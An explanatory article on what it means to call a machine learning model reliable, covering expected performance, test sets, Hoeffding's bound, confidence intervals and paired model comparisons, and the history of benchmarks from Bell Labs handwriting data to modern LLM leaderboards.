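# Reliability as expected performance in machine learning, and how benchmarks are used to certify it

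## What it means to call a model reliable

In machine learning, a model is reliable to the degree that it performs well on average over a stated population of cases. Researchers estimate its average performance by testing it on questions they already have the answers to, and they usually report the result as a percentage. Writing about AI also uses older meanings of "reliable" from engineering, psychological testing and the theory of knowledge, and a system can do well in one sense and badly in another.

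### One filter, 1,000 emails

A spam filter makes a convenient example. It takes in an email and puts out one of two labels, "spam" or "not spam". Any rule of this kind, from inputs to outputs, is a *model*. In machine learning nobody writes the rule out by hand. Engineers collect emails that people have already labelled and run a program that adjusts the rule until its outputs mostly agree with those labels, a process they call training. Each email is a *case*, and the label a person gave it is the *correct answer*. ("Correct" is partly a convention here, since one reader's spam is another reader's newsletter, but the test has to settle on something.)

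Suppose the engineers kept 1,000 labelled emails out of training to use as a *test set*. They need separate emails because a model can do well on its training emails just by memorizing the answers, which doesn't show how it will handle new mail. They run the filter on the test set and apply a *scoring rule* that gives one point for a right label and none for a wrong one. The filter gets 950 right, so its *score*, the average number of points per case, is 0.95, or 95 percent. Under this rule, the score is called accuracy. A firm that is especially worried about missing customers' emails might instead deduct ten points for every genuine email in the spam folder and only one for every advertisement in the inbox. The most accurate filter could easily score lower than another filter under that rule.

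The 1,000 test emails matter mainly because they help the owner of a mail system predict how the filter will handle future mail. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls performance on the questions in the test "benchmark accuracy" and performance across the wider population of similar questions "generalized accuracy". Generalized accuracy is an example of *expected performance*, the average score a model would get over all cases in a stated population, weighted by how often each case occurs. The filter's 95 percent score on the test emails is an estimate of its expected performance.

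A model's expected performance depends on how often each kind of input occurs. Suppose a mail filter is right on 98 percent of advertising and newsletters and 83 percent of personal letters. In an office where 80 percent of the mail is advertising and newsletters and 20 percent is personal letters, its expected performance is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.83 = 0.95. In an office with the proportions reversed, the same filter's expected performance is 0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.83 = 0.86. Reliability in this sense belongs to a model together with a population, so "this filter is 95 percent reliable" is incomplete unless it specifies the mail. Statisticians call a population with its frequencies a distribution. Test items come from the *test distribution*, and the inputs a system receives in use come from the *deployment distribution*.

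### Benchmarks, suites and agents

A test that one team builds for its own spam filter becomes a *benchmark* when other teams can use it too. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives a benchmark four components: a learning problem that fixes what the model has to predict, a standard dataset with separate training and evaluation parts, a scoring rule (the "evaluation metric"), and a public leaderboard that ranks models by score. Its example is MNIST, from 1998, in which the model has to identify a handwritten digit from a small greyscale image. The leaderboard still exists, though current methods get about 99.87 percent right and researchers regard the problem as essentially solved. To turn the spam filter test into a benchmark, the team would publish the emails, the split and the scoring rule, and post everybody's results in one table.

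A benchmark needs a problem, a dataset and a scoring rule to measure a model's performance, but it doesn't need a leaderboard. The leaderboard adds a comparison between models, and a model can rank first with a poor score if its competitors do worse.

Language models need more elaborate scoring. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, separates multiple-choice tests from open-ended ones in its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). Multiple-choice answers are as easy to mark as spam labels. An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, so evaluators write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and often have another language model do the marking. The guide also recommends that evaluators write down beforehand which ability they want to measure, because a high score on a set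 of science questions supports a claim about scientific ability only if answering the questions requires it. *Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports a wider claim of this kind.

An *evaluation suite* is a collection of benchmarks that evaluators run together. SuperGLUE and HELM, two well-known suites for language models, each span several problems, datasets and scoring rules. Developers often average a suite's benchmark scores into one number. An equal-weight average over a law test, a coding test and an arithmetic test is the expected performance for a user whose requests resemble the test questions and are split evenly among the three subjects, but such a user may not exist.

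An AI *agent* is a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) describes tool-using agents as systems that retrieve information, call other software, plan sequences of actions and alter their digital or physical surroundings. An agent consists of a model, usually a language model, and a "harness", the software that processes inputs and carries out the model's tool calls. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, points out that a test of an agent measures the model and harness together.

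For agents, a case is a task, consisting of a starting situation and a criterion for success. Success often depends on the state of affairs after the agent has finished. An agent may report that it has booked a flight, for example, but it has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the booking database. One attempt at a task is a *run* (Anthropic prefers "trial"). Since the same agent can behave differently from run to run, its expected performance is an average over both runs and tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes the average rate of task success as the dominant way of evaluating agents.

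### Four meanings of one word

The average-performance sense comes from statistical learning theory, the mathematical study of what we can infer about future cases from a sample of past ones. Grote, Genin and Sullivan (2024), in *Reliability in Machine Learning*, call this the theory of reliability "native to machine learning" and trace its basics to Soviet mathematicians of the 1960s. In their example, which also uses spam, emails and their labels are random draws from a fixed probability distribution, and a filter's accuracy is the probability that it labels a draw correctly. Reliability is then accuracy on draws from the same distribution as the training data. If the scoring rule is something other than right-or-wrong, the probability becomes an expected value, the mean score over the distribution. The average can also be over a different population, and people often want the figure for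 another one that they can name.

Grote and colleagues treat this as an ideal case. Much of their survey concerns what happens when its assumptions fail, or when a doctor or a judge has to weigh a model's output against other evidence. But "native" seems the right word for expected performance, because it is the quantity that the field's own theorems give guarantees about.

Engineers, by contrast, call an item reliable if it does its job without failing for a given time under given conditions, a definition that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the agency's risk management framework, takes from an international standard. For software, the American National Standards Institute defines reliability as the probability that a program runs without failure for a specified period in a specified environment. This probability can be much lower than average accuracy. If the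 spam filter's errors are independent of one another, its chance of getting the next 10 emails all right is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60 percent. For the next 100 emails, the chance is about 0.6 percent. To be 95 percent reliable over 100 emails, the filter could make only about one error in every 1,950.

The engineering and machine learning senses of reliability can coincide. Some systems, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, act only when a particular demand arrives, and engineers measure their reliability by the probability of failure on demand. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to language models, weighting the demands by an "operational profile", a probability distribution over what users ask for. If a failure is a wrong answer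 and the profile is the stated population, then the expected accuracy is one minus the probability of failure on demand.

Engineers rarely define failure that simply, however. Pan and colleagues want the definition to include unauthorized actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools. For models that generate reasoning, they count a right answer reached by invalid reasoning as a failure, and they count it as a success when a system detects that its reasoning is incomplete and passes the case to a person. By their definitions, average benchmark accuracy measures capability, not reliability.

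The disagreement over what "reliable" means is partly verbal, but it also has practical consequences. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that NIST's framework defines reliability as operation without failure, while benchmark evaluations measure accuracy almost exclusively. An organisation that cites the framework and then reports a benchmark score has therefore not measured reliability as the framework defines it.

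In psychological and educational testing, reliability is a property of the measurement, not of the person tested. *Test Reliability* (Livingston, 2018) explains it as the consistency of scores across different occasions, editions of a test or raters. The idea transfers to machine learning if we treat the benchmark as the exam and the models as the candidates, a comparison that Freiesleben and Zezulka develop at length. For example, a filter might classify 508, 489 and 503 emails correctly on three fresh test sets of 1,000 emails each. These results lie within two percentage points of one another, so the measurement is fairly repeatable, even though the filter does no better than a coin toss.

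A repeatable measurement can also be wrong every time. If whoever labelled the emails habitually marked newsletters as spam, the same error would distort every score. Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, note that bias can lower a test's validity, roughly the soundness of the conclusions people draw from it, without affecting its reliability. Their chapter also describes a concept similar to expected performance, the "true score" of classical test theory, which is the expected value of a candidate's scores over repetitions of the measurement. The investigator decides what counts as a repetition, such as new questions, a new day or a new marker. Reliability concerns how far the observed scores scatter around the true score.

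The philosophical sense is the closest to the one in machine learning. A process that produces beliefs, such as eyesight or memory, is reliable if most of those beliefs are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) credits Alvin Goldman's 1979 paper "What Is Justified Belief?" with the proposal that this kind of reliability is what makes a belief justified. The share of true beliefs must be well above one half but need not reach 1, and the theory leaves the exact threshold vague. If we treat the filter's labels as beliefs, the share that are true is its accuracy. Philosophers have disagreed about whether to count only situations that actually occur or possible ones as well, whereas a statistician settles this by specifying a distribution. Philosophers also use the reliability of a process to judge a particular belief, while an engineer who reports 95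 percent accuracy is making a claim about the mail as a whole.

### What an average leaves open

People ordinarily mean more by "reliable" than any one of these definitions covers. In the essay *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan observe that a reliable coworker gets the same thing right today and tomorrow, copes when conditions are imperfect, admits when they are unsure, and makes mistakes that are more likely to be fixable than catastrophic.

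Nobody can tell from the 95 percent figure alone whether the answer key was right, whether some of the test emails were in the training data, or whether the test emails resemble the mail the filter will receive. A language model used as the filter might also label the same email differently on a second run. The 50 errors could be spread across all senders or fall entirely on one customer, and any of them could be an advertisement that reached an inbox or a court summons that was blocked.

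## What a test score proves about average performance

The spam filter from the previous section got 950 of 1,000 test emails right. Its expected performance could be somewhat higher or lower than 95 percent. The engineers can use statistical theory to estimate how large the difference could be, provided they collected the test emails in the right way and kept them out of the filter's development.

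### Expected and empirical error

Theorists usually count mistakes instead of successes. A loss function, written ℓ, gives each answer a number, which for the filter is 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. Freiesleben and Zezulka define the *empirical error* of a model f as its average loss on the n cases of a test set:

R̂(f) = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Here x₁ is the first case, f(x₁) is the model's answer and y₁ is the correct answer. The filter's empirical error is 50/1,000 = 0.05, and its score is one minus that. The *expected error* is the average loss over the whole population:

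R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

X is a random case from the population, Y is its correct answer, and E is the average over all possible draws, weighted by their probability. Nobody can compute R(f) for the spam filter, because the population includes emails that people haven't written yet. R̂(f) is an estimate of R(f).

The loss can also be a sum of money. *Machine Learning The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) describes a fire alarm for a house worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner. A needless visit from the fire brigade costs 2,000 kroner and a missed fire costs the house, so the same alarm would have a different expected error in a more expensive house.

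Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions under which the empirical error is a valid measure of the expected error, and they call them conditions of *internal validity*:

- The test data are independent of the model, which rules out using them for training.
- The cases are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Statisticians abbreviate this to "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed".
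- There are enough cases for the average to come close to the expected value.

Independent draws are easy to arrange for a spam filter but harder for an agent. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues consider the i.i.d. assumption appropriate when a language model starts every task in a fresh session. If an agent carries its memory from one task to the next, an early mistake can cause later ones, and 100 tasks may provide only as much information as far fewer independent trials.

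### Choosing and grading with the same data

Seldin's extreme example of a model that memorizes its training data is 1-nearest-neighbour. An email filter that uses this method gives each email the label of the most similar email in its training collection. If the engineers test the filter on that same collection, it makes no mistakes, because each email's closest match is itself.

The same bias arises less obviously when engineers use test data only to choose between finished models. Imagine 100 filters that label emails by tossing a coin. Each has an expected accuracy of 50 percent, and on 1,000 test emails most will score between 47 and 53 percent. The best of the 100 will typically score about 54 percent by luck. An engineer who picks that filter and reports its score overstates its accuracy by about four points, even though the score of any one filter chosen before the test would have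 been an unbiased estimate. Seldin compares this to picking an archer for a competition after each candidate takes one trial shot. With enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye.

Engineers usually deal with this by splitting their data three ways. They train candidate models on the training set, pick a winner with a *validation set*, and score the winner on the test set. Grote and colleagues, who call using the same data to choose a model and to score it "double dipping", conclude that a test set can validly be used only once. In Seldin's example of how engineers break this rule, a team dislikes its nearest-neighbour model's test score, trains a neural network instead, and adopts it after it does better on the test set. The neural network's score is then biased upwards, because the team used the test set to choose it. Splitting also leaves less data for training, since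 the engineers can't train on the emails in the test set.

A team that has compared several models on one test set can correct for the number of models. According to *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019), if a team chooses all k models before seeing the test data, the possible error across all of them grows only with the square root of log(k)/n, where n is the number of test examples. The error can grow much faster if the team uses earlier test results to design each new model, as happens with public benchmarks.

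### Hoeffding's bound

An inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 shows how many cases are enough. For n independent scores between 0 and 1, and any margin ε,

P(|score − expected performance| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

where exp(a) is the number 2.718… raised to the power a. The left side is the probability that the test misleads by ε or more. Bloch, Davenport and Romberg (2024) state the bound in the same form for the empirical and expected error of a single classification rule.

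The proof, which Seldin gives in full, starts from a fact called Markov's inequality. If a quantity is never negative and averages M, the probability that it reaches t is at most M/t. For example, if people in a queue wait five minutes on average, at most a tenth of them can wait 50 minutes or more, because a larger share would by itself pull the average above five.

Let μ be the expected performance, and let S be the sum of the n differences between the individual scores and μ. The test score is too high by at least ε exactly when S is at least nε. S can be negative, so Markov's inequality doesn't apply to it directly, but it does apply to exp(λS) for any positive number λ. This gives

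P(S ≥ nε) ≤ E[exp(λS)] / exp(λnε)

Since S is a sum, exp(λS) is a product with one factor for each case. If the cases are independent, the average of the product equals the product of the averages. The proof uses independence in this step, and without it the conclusion can fail completely. For example, if a test set consists of one email copied 1,000 times, the score will be 0 or 100 percent, and adding more copies won't change that.

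Next comes a result known as Hoeffding's lemma, by which each of the n factors averages at most exp(λ²/8). The 8 comes from the fact that a score between 0 and 1 can have a variance (the average squared distance from its mean) of at most 1/4, and it reaches 1/4 only when it is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. Multiplying the n factors gives at most exp(nλ²/8), so

P(S ≥ nε) ≤ exp(nλ²/8 − λnε)

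This holds for every positive λ, so we choose the λ that makes the right side smallest, which is λ = 4ε. Substituting it gives exp(2nε² − 4nε²) = exp(−2nε²). The same argument gives the same bound for scores that are too low by ε or more, and adding the two bounds gives the factor of 2 in front.

To find how many cases a test needs, we set the right side equal to the risk we are willing to take, δ, and solve for n:

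n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For a 5 percent risk of being off by one percentage point or more, n = ln(40)/0.0002, or about 18,400 cases. A margin of half a point takes four times as many, about 73,800. If the engineers had fixed 100 filters in advance and wanted all 100 scores to be within one point, they would replace 2/δ with 200/δ and need about 41,500 cases.

These numbers are the same for a spam filter and a medical diagnosis system, and they don't depend on how complicated the model is or how large the population is. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, says that the best way to test a predictor, from a theoretical perspective, is on a sufficiently large fresh dataset. It adds that researchers would hardly need test sets if they had a usable theoretical guarantee.

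Hoeffding's bound is valid but often loose. One of Seldin's examples is the chance of getting at least eight heads in ten tosses of a fair coin. Markov's inequality gives an upper limit of 62.5 percent, and the one-sided Hoeffding bound lowers this to about 17 percent, while the exact probability is about 5.5 percent.

### Plus or minus 1.35 points

Hoeffding's bound has to cover models that are right half the time, whose scores vary the most. If a model is right with probability p, the variance of its score on one case is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only 0.0475 when p is 0.95. An evaluator who accounts for the lower variance of an accurate model can use far fewer cases.

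The usual way to do so relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve. The width of the curve is the *standard error*:

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

About 95 percent of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre. If a model's true accuracy is 95 percent, an evaluator therefore needs 1.96² × 0.0475/0.01² cases, or about 1,800, to estimate it to within one percentage point with about 95 percent confidence. That is a tenth of the number from Hoeffding's bound, though at 50 percent accuracy the evaluator would need about 9,600. However, the formula is an approximation, and the evaluator has to substitute the observed score for the unknown p.

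For the filter that got 950 out of 1,000 right, the standard error is √(0.0475/1,000) = 0.0069. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.0135, so the result is 95 percent plus or minus 1.35 points. This range, from 93.65 to 96.35 percent, is called a 95 percent *confidence interval*. Hoeffding's bound gives plus or minus 4.3 points for the same test.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions next to every benchmark score. But *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a finding that only 16 percent of more than 400 published benchmark papers report any statistics.

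The bell curve is a poor approximation on small tests. For a filter that gets 19 of 20 emails right, the formula gives an interval from 85 to 105 percent, even though accuracy can't exceed 100 percent. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated models whose true accuracy they knew, gave each model many random tests, and counted how many of the resulting intervals contained the true accuracy. With 100 questions per test, the 95 percent intervals contained it only 92.5 percent of the time, and shorter tests did worse. This affects benchmarks that people take seriously, including AIME, which has 15 competition mathematics problems, and MLE-Bench, which has 75 machine learning contests.

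Better formulas are just as easy to run. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either the 1927 Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval. For a score of 19 out of 20, the Wilson interval is 76 to 99 percent. For 950 out of 1,000, it is 93.5 to 96.2 percent, almost the same range as the simple formula gives. Arawjo ran simulations for tests of under 100 items and warns against another popular method, the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the test results. Arawjo's software gives no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

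These intervals don't account for marking errors. This matters when a language model does the marking, because such judges tend to favour long or confident answers, among other biases. If one of two equally good systems writes longer answers, the judge may rate it higher, and a larger test will only make the difference look more certain. Arawjo found that false positives persist even when the judge agrees closely with human markers, and that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, they are most common when agreement is "almost perfect". Prediction-powered inference corrects for the judge's bias by estimating it from a random subset of the answers that people also mark.

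### Comparing two models

Suppose a second filter gets 940 of the same 1,000 emails right. If we treat the two scores as separate measurements, the variances add up, and the margin on the one-point difference is 1.96 × √(0.0475/1,000 + 0.0564/1,000), or 2.0 points. But the filters took the same test, and an email that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. A *paired* comparison uses this by looking at the emails one at a time:

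| | Second filter right | Second filter wrong |
|---|---|---|
| First filter right | 915 | 35 |
| First filter wrong | 25 | 25 |

The filters differ on only 60 emails. The first filter's score minus the second's is 1 on 35 emails, −1 on 25 and 0 on the other 940. These differences average 0.01 and have a variance of 0.06 − 0.01² = 0.0599. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0599/1,000), or about 1.5 points, so the first filter's true lead could be anywhere from −0.5 to 2.5 points. As a check, if the filters were equally good, each of the 60 disagreements would be like a fair coin toss, and 60 tosses split at least as unevenly as 35 to 25 about a quarter of the time.

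A leaderboard would still rank the first filter highest. By a formula in Miller's paper, the engineers would need about 4,700 emails to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true one-point lead between filters that disagree this often. In Miller's own example, detecting a three-point lead between two models whose question scores vary more requires 969 questions. Miller suggests that new benchmarks contain at least 1,000 questions.

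Readers of a leaderboard rarely see the individual answers, but Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives a way to estimate the margin on a difference from a published score and the number of questions. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the paired variance was usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the two. For the two filters, this method gives a margin of 1.35 points instead of 1.5.

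Miller also shows how error bars can reverse a conclusion, using scores for two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Galleon leads by 2.5 points on MATH, a set of 5,000 mathematics problems, and the confidence interval on that lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points. Dreadnought leads by 3.1 points on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and by 2.7 points on MGSM, which has 2,500 school mathematics questions in several languages. The intervals on both of Dreadnought's leads include zero. Only Galleon's lead is hard to explain by chance, even though Dreadnought scored higher on two of the three tests and by wider margins.

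### Related questions and repeated runs

MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 problems, each given in ten languages. A model that can't solve a problem in French will probably fail it in German too, so the ten versions provide less information than ten separate problems would. Statisticians call such groups of related questions clusters. In the extreme case, where a model gets either all or none of each cluster of ten right, a test of 1,000 questions has only 100 independent results, and a margin of 1.35 points grows to 4.3.

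Real cases fall in between. A *clustered standard error* adds a term for the correlation between scores in the same group. Miller computed it for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. It was 1.10 times the ordinary standard error on RACE-H, a reading test, 1.88 times on MGSM, and 3.05 times on DROP. DROP asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but at that ratio it is about as precise as a test with 1,030 unrelated questions. Miller concludes that the intervals Meta published for its Llama 3 models on reading tests were probably too narrow. The correction needs a fair number of groups, and Bowyer and colleagues found that it still produced unreliable intervals on small tests.

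Language models add another source of uncertainty, because they can answer the same question differently on each run. Running the test several times and averaging reduces this part. If V is the variance between questions (some are harder than others), W is the average variance between runs of the same question, and K is the number of runs, then

variance of the score = (V + W/K)/n

Miller works this out for a test on which the chance of a right answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so V is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Two runs per question cut the total variance by a third and four runs cut it by half, but no number of runs can cut it by more than two thirds. Ten runs of a 1,000-question test therefore give a less precise estimate than one run of a 10,000-question test, and an evaluator who puts all 10,000 answers from the ten runs into the simple formula will get an interval that is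 too narrow.

Miller advises against trying to remove the variation by lowering the model's *temperature*, a setting that controls how much randomness goes into its answers. On a true-or-false version of the same test, a model at temperature zero always gets a question right if its chance of success was above one half, and always gets it wrong if the chance was below. W drops to zero, but V triples to 1/4. The total is the same as for a single run at the normal temperature, and further runs can no longer reduce it. Lowering the temperature can also change the average score.

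For comparisons between models, Wang found that W is usually larger than V, so averaging over runs helps a lot. On HumanEval, with models near 50 percent, a comparison that uses one run and ignores the pairing can detect only differences of about 11 points or more. Pairing or averaging alone lowers this to 8, and using both lowers it to between 2 and 4. Wang also criticises running a test several times and reporting the spread as its margin of error, because the spread reflects only W. A model that always gives the same answers has a spread of zero, even though a different set of 1,000 questions could have produced a different score.

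### NIST's two accuracies

Whether V belongs in the margin depends on what the evaluator wants to know. In its February 2026 report, *AI 800-3*, NIST argues that evaluators often leave this unstated. Benchmark accuracy covers only the test questions, so if the spam filter always gives the same label to the same email, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 95 percent, with no margin. The margin on generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions ended up on the test. Most evaluators want generalized accuracy, but Wang mentions an exception in driving theory tests where the whole list of questions is public and a learner needs to know only those.

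NIST tested 22 leading language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). The report compares the simple formula, which divides the standard deviation of the results by √n, with two alternatives. For benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, NIST found the simple intervals much too wide because they include variation between questions, which adds no uncertainty when the test is fixed. For generalized accuracy, the simple intervals were valid, and running each question more times made them narrower. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, meaning that one model was clearly better on those particular questions but might not be on a new set of the same kind.

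The narrowest intervals for generalized accuracy came from a *generalized linear mixed model*, a technique that is common in other sciences and rare in AI evaluation. In its simplest form it gives each language model an ability a and each question a difficulty d, and assumes that

ln(p/(1 − p)) = a − d

where p is the chance that the model answers that question correctly. A model with ability 2 has an 88 percent chance on a question of difficulty 0 and a 50 percent chance on one of difficulty 2. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates everything at once from all the models' answers. Since 22 models have tried each question, the estimate for any one of them can draw on what the others' answers show about which questions are hard.

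The gain in precision depends on the extra assumptions being roughly true, and NIST notes that evaluators can check some of them against the data. The estimates also showed that chemistry was the hardest subject on GPQA-Diamond for these models, and that the question writers' difficulty ratings were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. A set of the models averaged about 83 percent on each of two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, but their results varied in different ways. In "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, their results on any one question were mostly consistent, and they did much better on some questions than on others. In "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid, the questions were more similar in difficulty and the results on each were less consistent.

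Arawjo observes that the NIST report deals only with right-or-wrong scores and includes a warning that very small benchmarks limit what any method in the method's statistical family can do. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) applies a similar model to leaderboards for agents, where the harness also affects the score. A harness that helps every language model equally doesn't change the ranking, but one that suits some models better than others can. Adding tasks doesn't average out that effect, so evaluators have to try more harnesses.

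### What the 95 percent refers to

Before the engineers collect the test emails, there is a 95 percent chance that the interval they will compute will contain the filter's expected accuracy. Once they have a result of "95 percent plus or minus 1.35 points", they can't conclude that the expected accuracy has a 95 percent probability of lying in that range, because the expected accuracy is a fixed number and only the selection of emails was random. As Grote and colleagues put it, the guarantee "holds only before we sample", and an unrepresentative sample can still mislead. Among many teams that follow the procedure correctly, about one in 20 will publish an interval that does not contain the expected accuracy, and they will be unable to tell from their results.

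A Bayesian interval gives the probability that the filter's accuracy lies in a particular range after the test, but it requires an assumption about how likely each accuracy was beforehand. If every accuracy from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely, 950 right answers out of 1,000 give a 95 percent probability that the filter's accuracy is between 93.5 and 96.2 percent. Someone who had seen 50 similar filters score around 80 percent might reasonably assume that accuracies near 80 percent were more likely, and end with a lower range.

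Both kinds of interval describe an average, so they don't show whether the errors fall mainly on one group of senders. If hospitals send 2 percent of the mail, the test set will contain about 20 of their emails, too few for a precise estimate even if the engineers scored them separately.

A test score also supports conclusions only about the population its test examples came from, even if they are a perfect random sample. The filter in the previous section was right on 95 percent of one office's mail but only 86 percent of another's. With a million test emails from the first office, the engineers could report 95 percent plus or minus 0.04 points, and that figure would still be nine points too high for the second. Miller's formulas assume that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen "super-population", but people who build benchmarks usually write or collect the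 questions, and it can be hard to say what population these represent.

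## Why the average score became the standard measure

The first machine learning benchmark was a sample of 50 people's handwriting. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky of Bell Labs built a scanner and used it to record 1,800 characters, the 26 capital letters and 10 digits from each writer. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, they then studied a recognition method by Woody Bledsoe of Sandia Labs and reported that they couldn't reproduce its results. Bledsoe asked for the data, and Highleyman mailed it to him on punch cards.

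Bledsoe trained on 40 of the writers and tested on the other 10, possibly the first time anyone had split a dataset this way. His method got about 60 percent of the characters wrong. Chao Kong Chow of the Burroughs Corporation used the same data and split and got 41.7 percent wrong, so anyone could see whose method was better. A team at the Stanford Research Institute later reduced the error to 31.7 percent, the best result so far, but called it "still far too high to be practical". People who tried to read the characters got 15.7 percent wrong. Highleyman had left the field by 1963, and fewer than 20 copies of the data may ever have existed.

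Benchmarks came back in the late 1980s because a funder wanted evidence of progress. Freiesleben and Zezulka recall that DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported the work of Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who in 1966 gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. After two decades of such promises, few agencies were keen to pay for AI. Charles Wayne, who ran a DARPA programme on speech recognition, asked NIST to create shared speech datasets and graded the programme by results on them. One of these datasets, TIMIT, has 630 speakers reading ten sentences each. Researchers could train freely on the public part of the data, but DARPA judged them on recordings their systems had never processed. This arrangement became known as the common task framework.

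The textbook chapter *Datasets* quotes the computational linguist Kenneth Ward Church, who called the project "glamour-and-deceit-proof". Church also remembered that researchers who at first objected to two tests a year ended up testing themselves every hour. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), DARPA's first speech benchmark, in 1987, showed that the most advanced AI of the time couldn't beat supposedly "dumb" statistical methods.

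The best-known benchmark of the next generation was ImageNet, in which a model sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. In 2012 a neural network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won its competition by a wide margin, and most of the field turned to neural networks.

Language models can attempt almost any task, so their developers report many scores. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt observes that chief executives now recite to shareholders their company's result on MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking* describes version 5.0 of the company's Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests in four equally weighted categories (knowledge work, coding, science and general). HLE-Diamond has 1,000 questions and the science test CritPt has 40, yet each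 test counts for 10 percent of the index, so one CritPt problem has the weight of 25 HLE-Diamond questions. The company acknowledges that the index may not suit every use, but considers it more useful than any other metric for comparing language models.

### The argument for average cost

Researchers score models by an average for several reasons, most of which have more to do with convenience than with why a user should care about the average.

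One reason is that training already works by lowering an average. In a 1961 dissertation, Highleyman proposed choosing the rule with the lowest average error on a sample, a method now known as empirical risk minimization. The average on a test set then measures how well that training carries over to new cases. This reasoning fits a spam filter better than a language model. A language model's basic training is to predict the next piece of text, but people don't buy one for its average success at that, and benchmarks for language models mostly score something else.

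A second reason is that a single number lets researchers rank models. If one filter is better with newsletters and another with personal letters, researchers must decide how to combine the two results before they can rank the filters. A ranking also gives researchers a target and can settle arguments. In the Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, 5,169 teams competed for $1 million by predicting how subscribers would rate films. Researchers had proposed a technique called matrix factorization for recommending films as early as 1998, but according to *Datasets*, its advantage over rival methods became clear only through the Netflix leaderboard. Other single numbers would also produce a ranking, such as a filter's accuracy on whichever group of senders it handles worst, but the average is easier to estimate than the accuracy on a small group.

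Scoring a model also doesn't require knowing how it works. Bledsoe's and Chow's methods could be tested on the same data even though they worked differently, and a company can submit a model without revealing how it built it. *Datasets* observes that, as a result, researchers with a record-breaking Chinese translation system may point out that none of them speaks Chinese, which suggests that they didn't tailor the system to the language. But median and worst-case scores don't require knowing how a model works either, so this advantage doesn't explain the choice of the average.

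The last reason is the only one that tells a decision-maker to prefer the average to other summaries. It applies when someone will use a model many times and each failure adds a known amount to the bill. Suppose a post office buys a machine to read postcodes, and every misread letter costs 50 cents to redirect. If cᵢ is the cost of letter i, then for N letters

E[c₁ + … + c_N] = N × (expected cost of one letter)

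so the machine with the lower average cost also has the lower expected total. A machine that misreads 2 percent of letters will cost about $10,000 per million letters, and one that misreads 3 percent about $15,000. If the misreads are independent of one another, each total will almost always land within $250 of those figures. The post office can therefore be practically certain that the first machine will save it money, and it has no reason to look at anything but the average. If some misreads cost more than others, it can put the costs into the scoring rule. Researchers who train systems to take sequences of actions usually build the same idea into the goal, which *Patterns, predictions, and actions* defines as making the expected sum of rewards as large as possible.

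Each part of this argument can fail. With only ten letters to sort, there is about a 60 percent chance that neither machine makes a mistake, and about a 14 percent chance that the worse machine makes fewer mistakes than the better one. The average is of little use for predicting what will happen to someone who uses a model only a few times.

Errors can also come in bunches. The million letters might arrive as 100 bulk mailings of 10,000 each, with the machine reading each mailing either entirely right or entirely wrong, depending on its typeface. With a 2 percent chance of failure per mailing, the expected cost is still $10,000, because the formula above holds even when errors aren't independent. But the year now has a 13 percent chance of costing nothing and a 14 percent chance of costing $20,000 or more. Handling a million letters no longer keeps the yearly cost near the average as reliably,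 and the post office might sensibly prefer a machine with a slightly higher average cost and fewer bad years.

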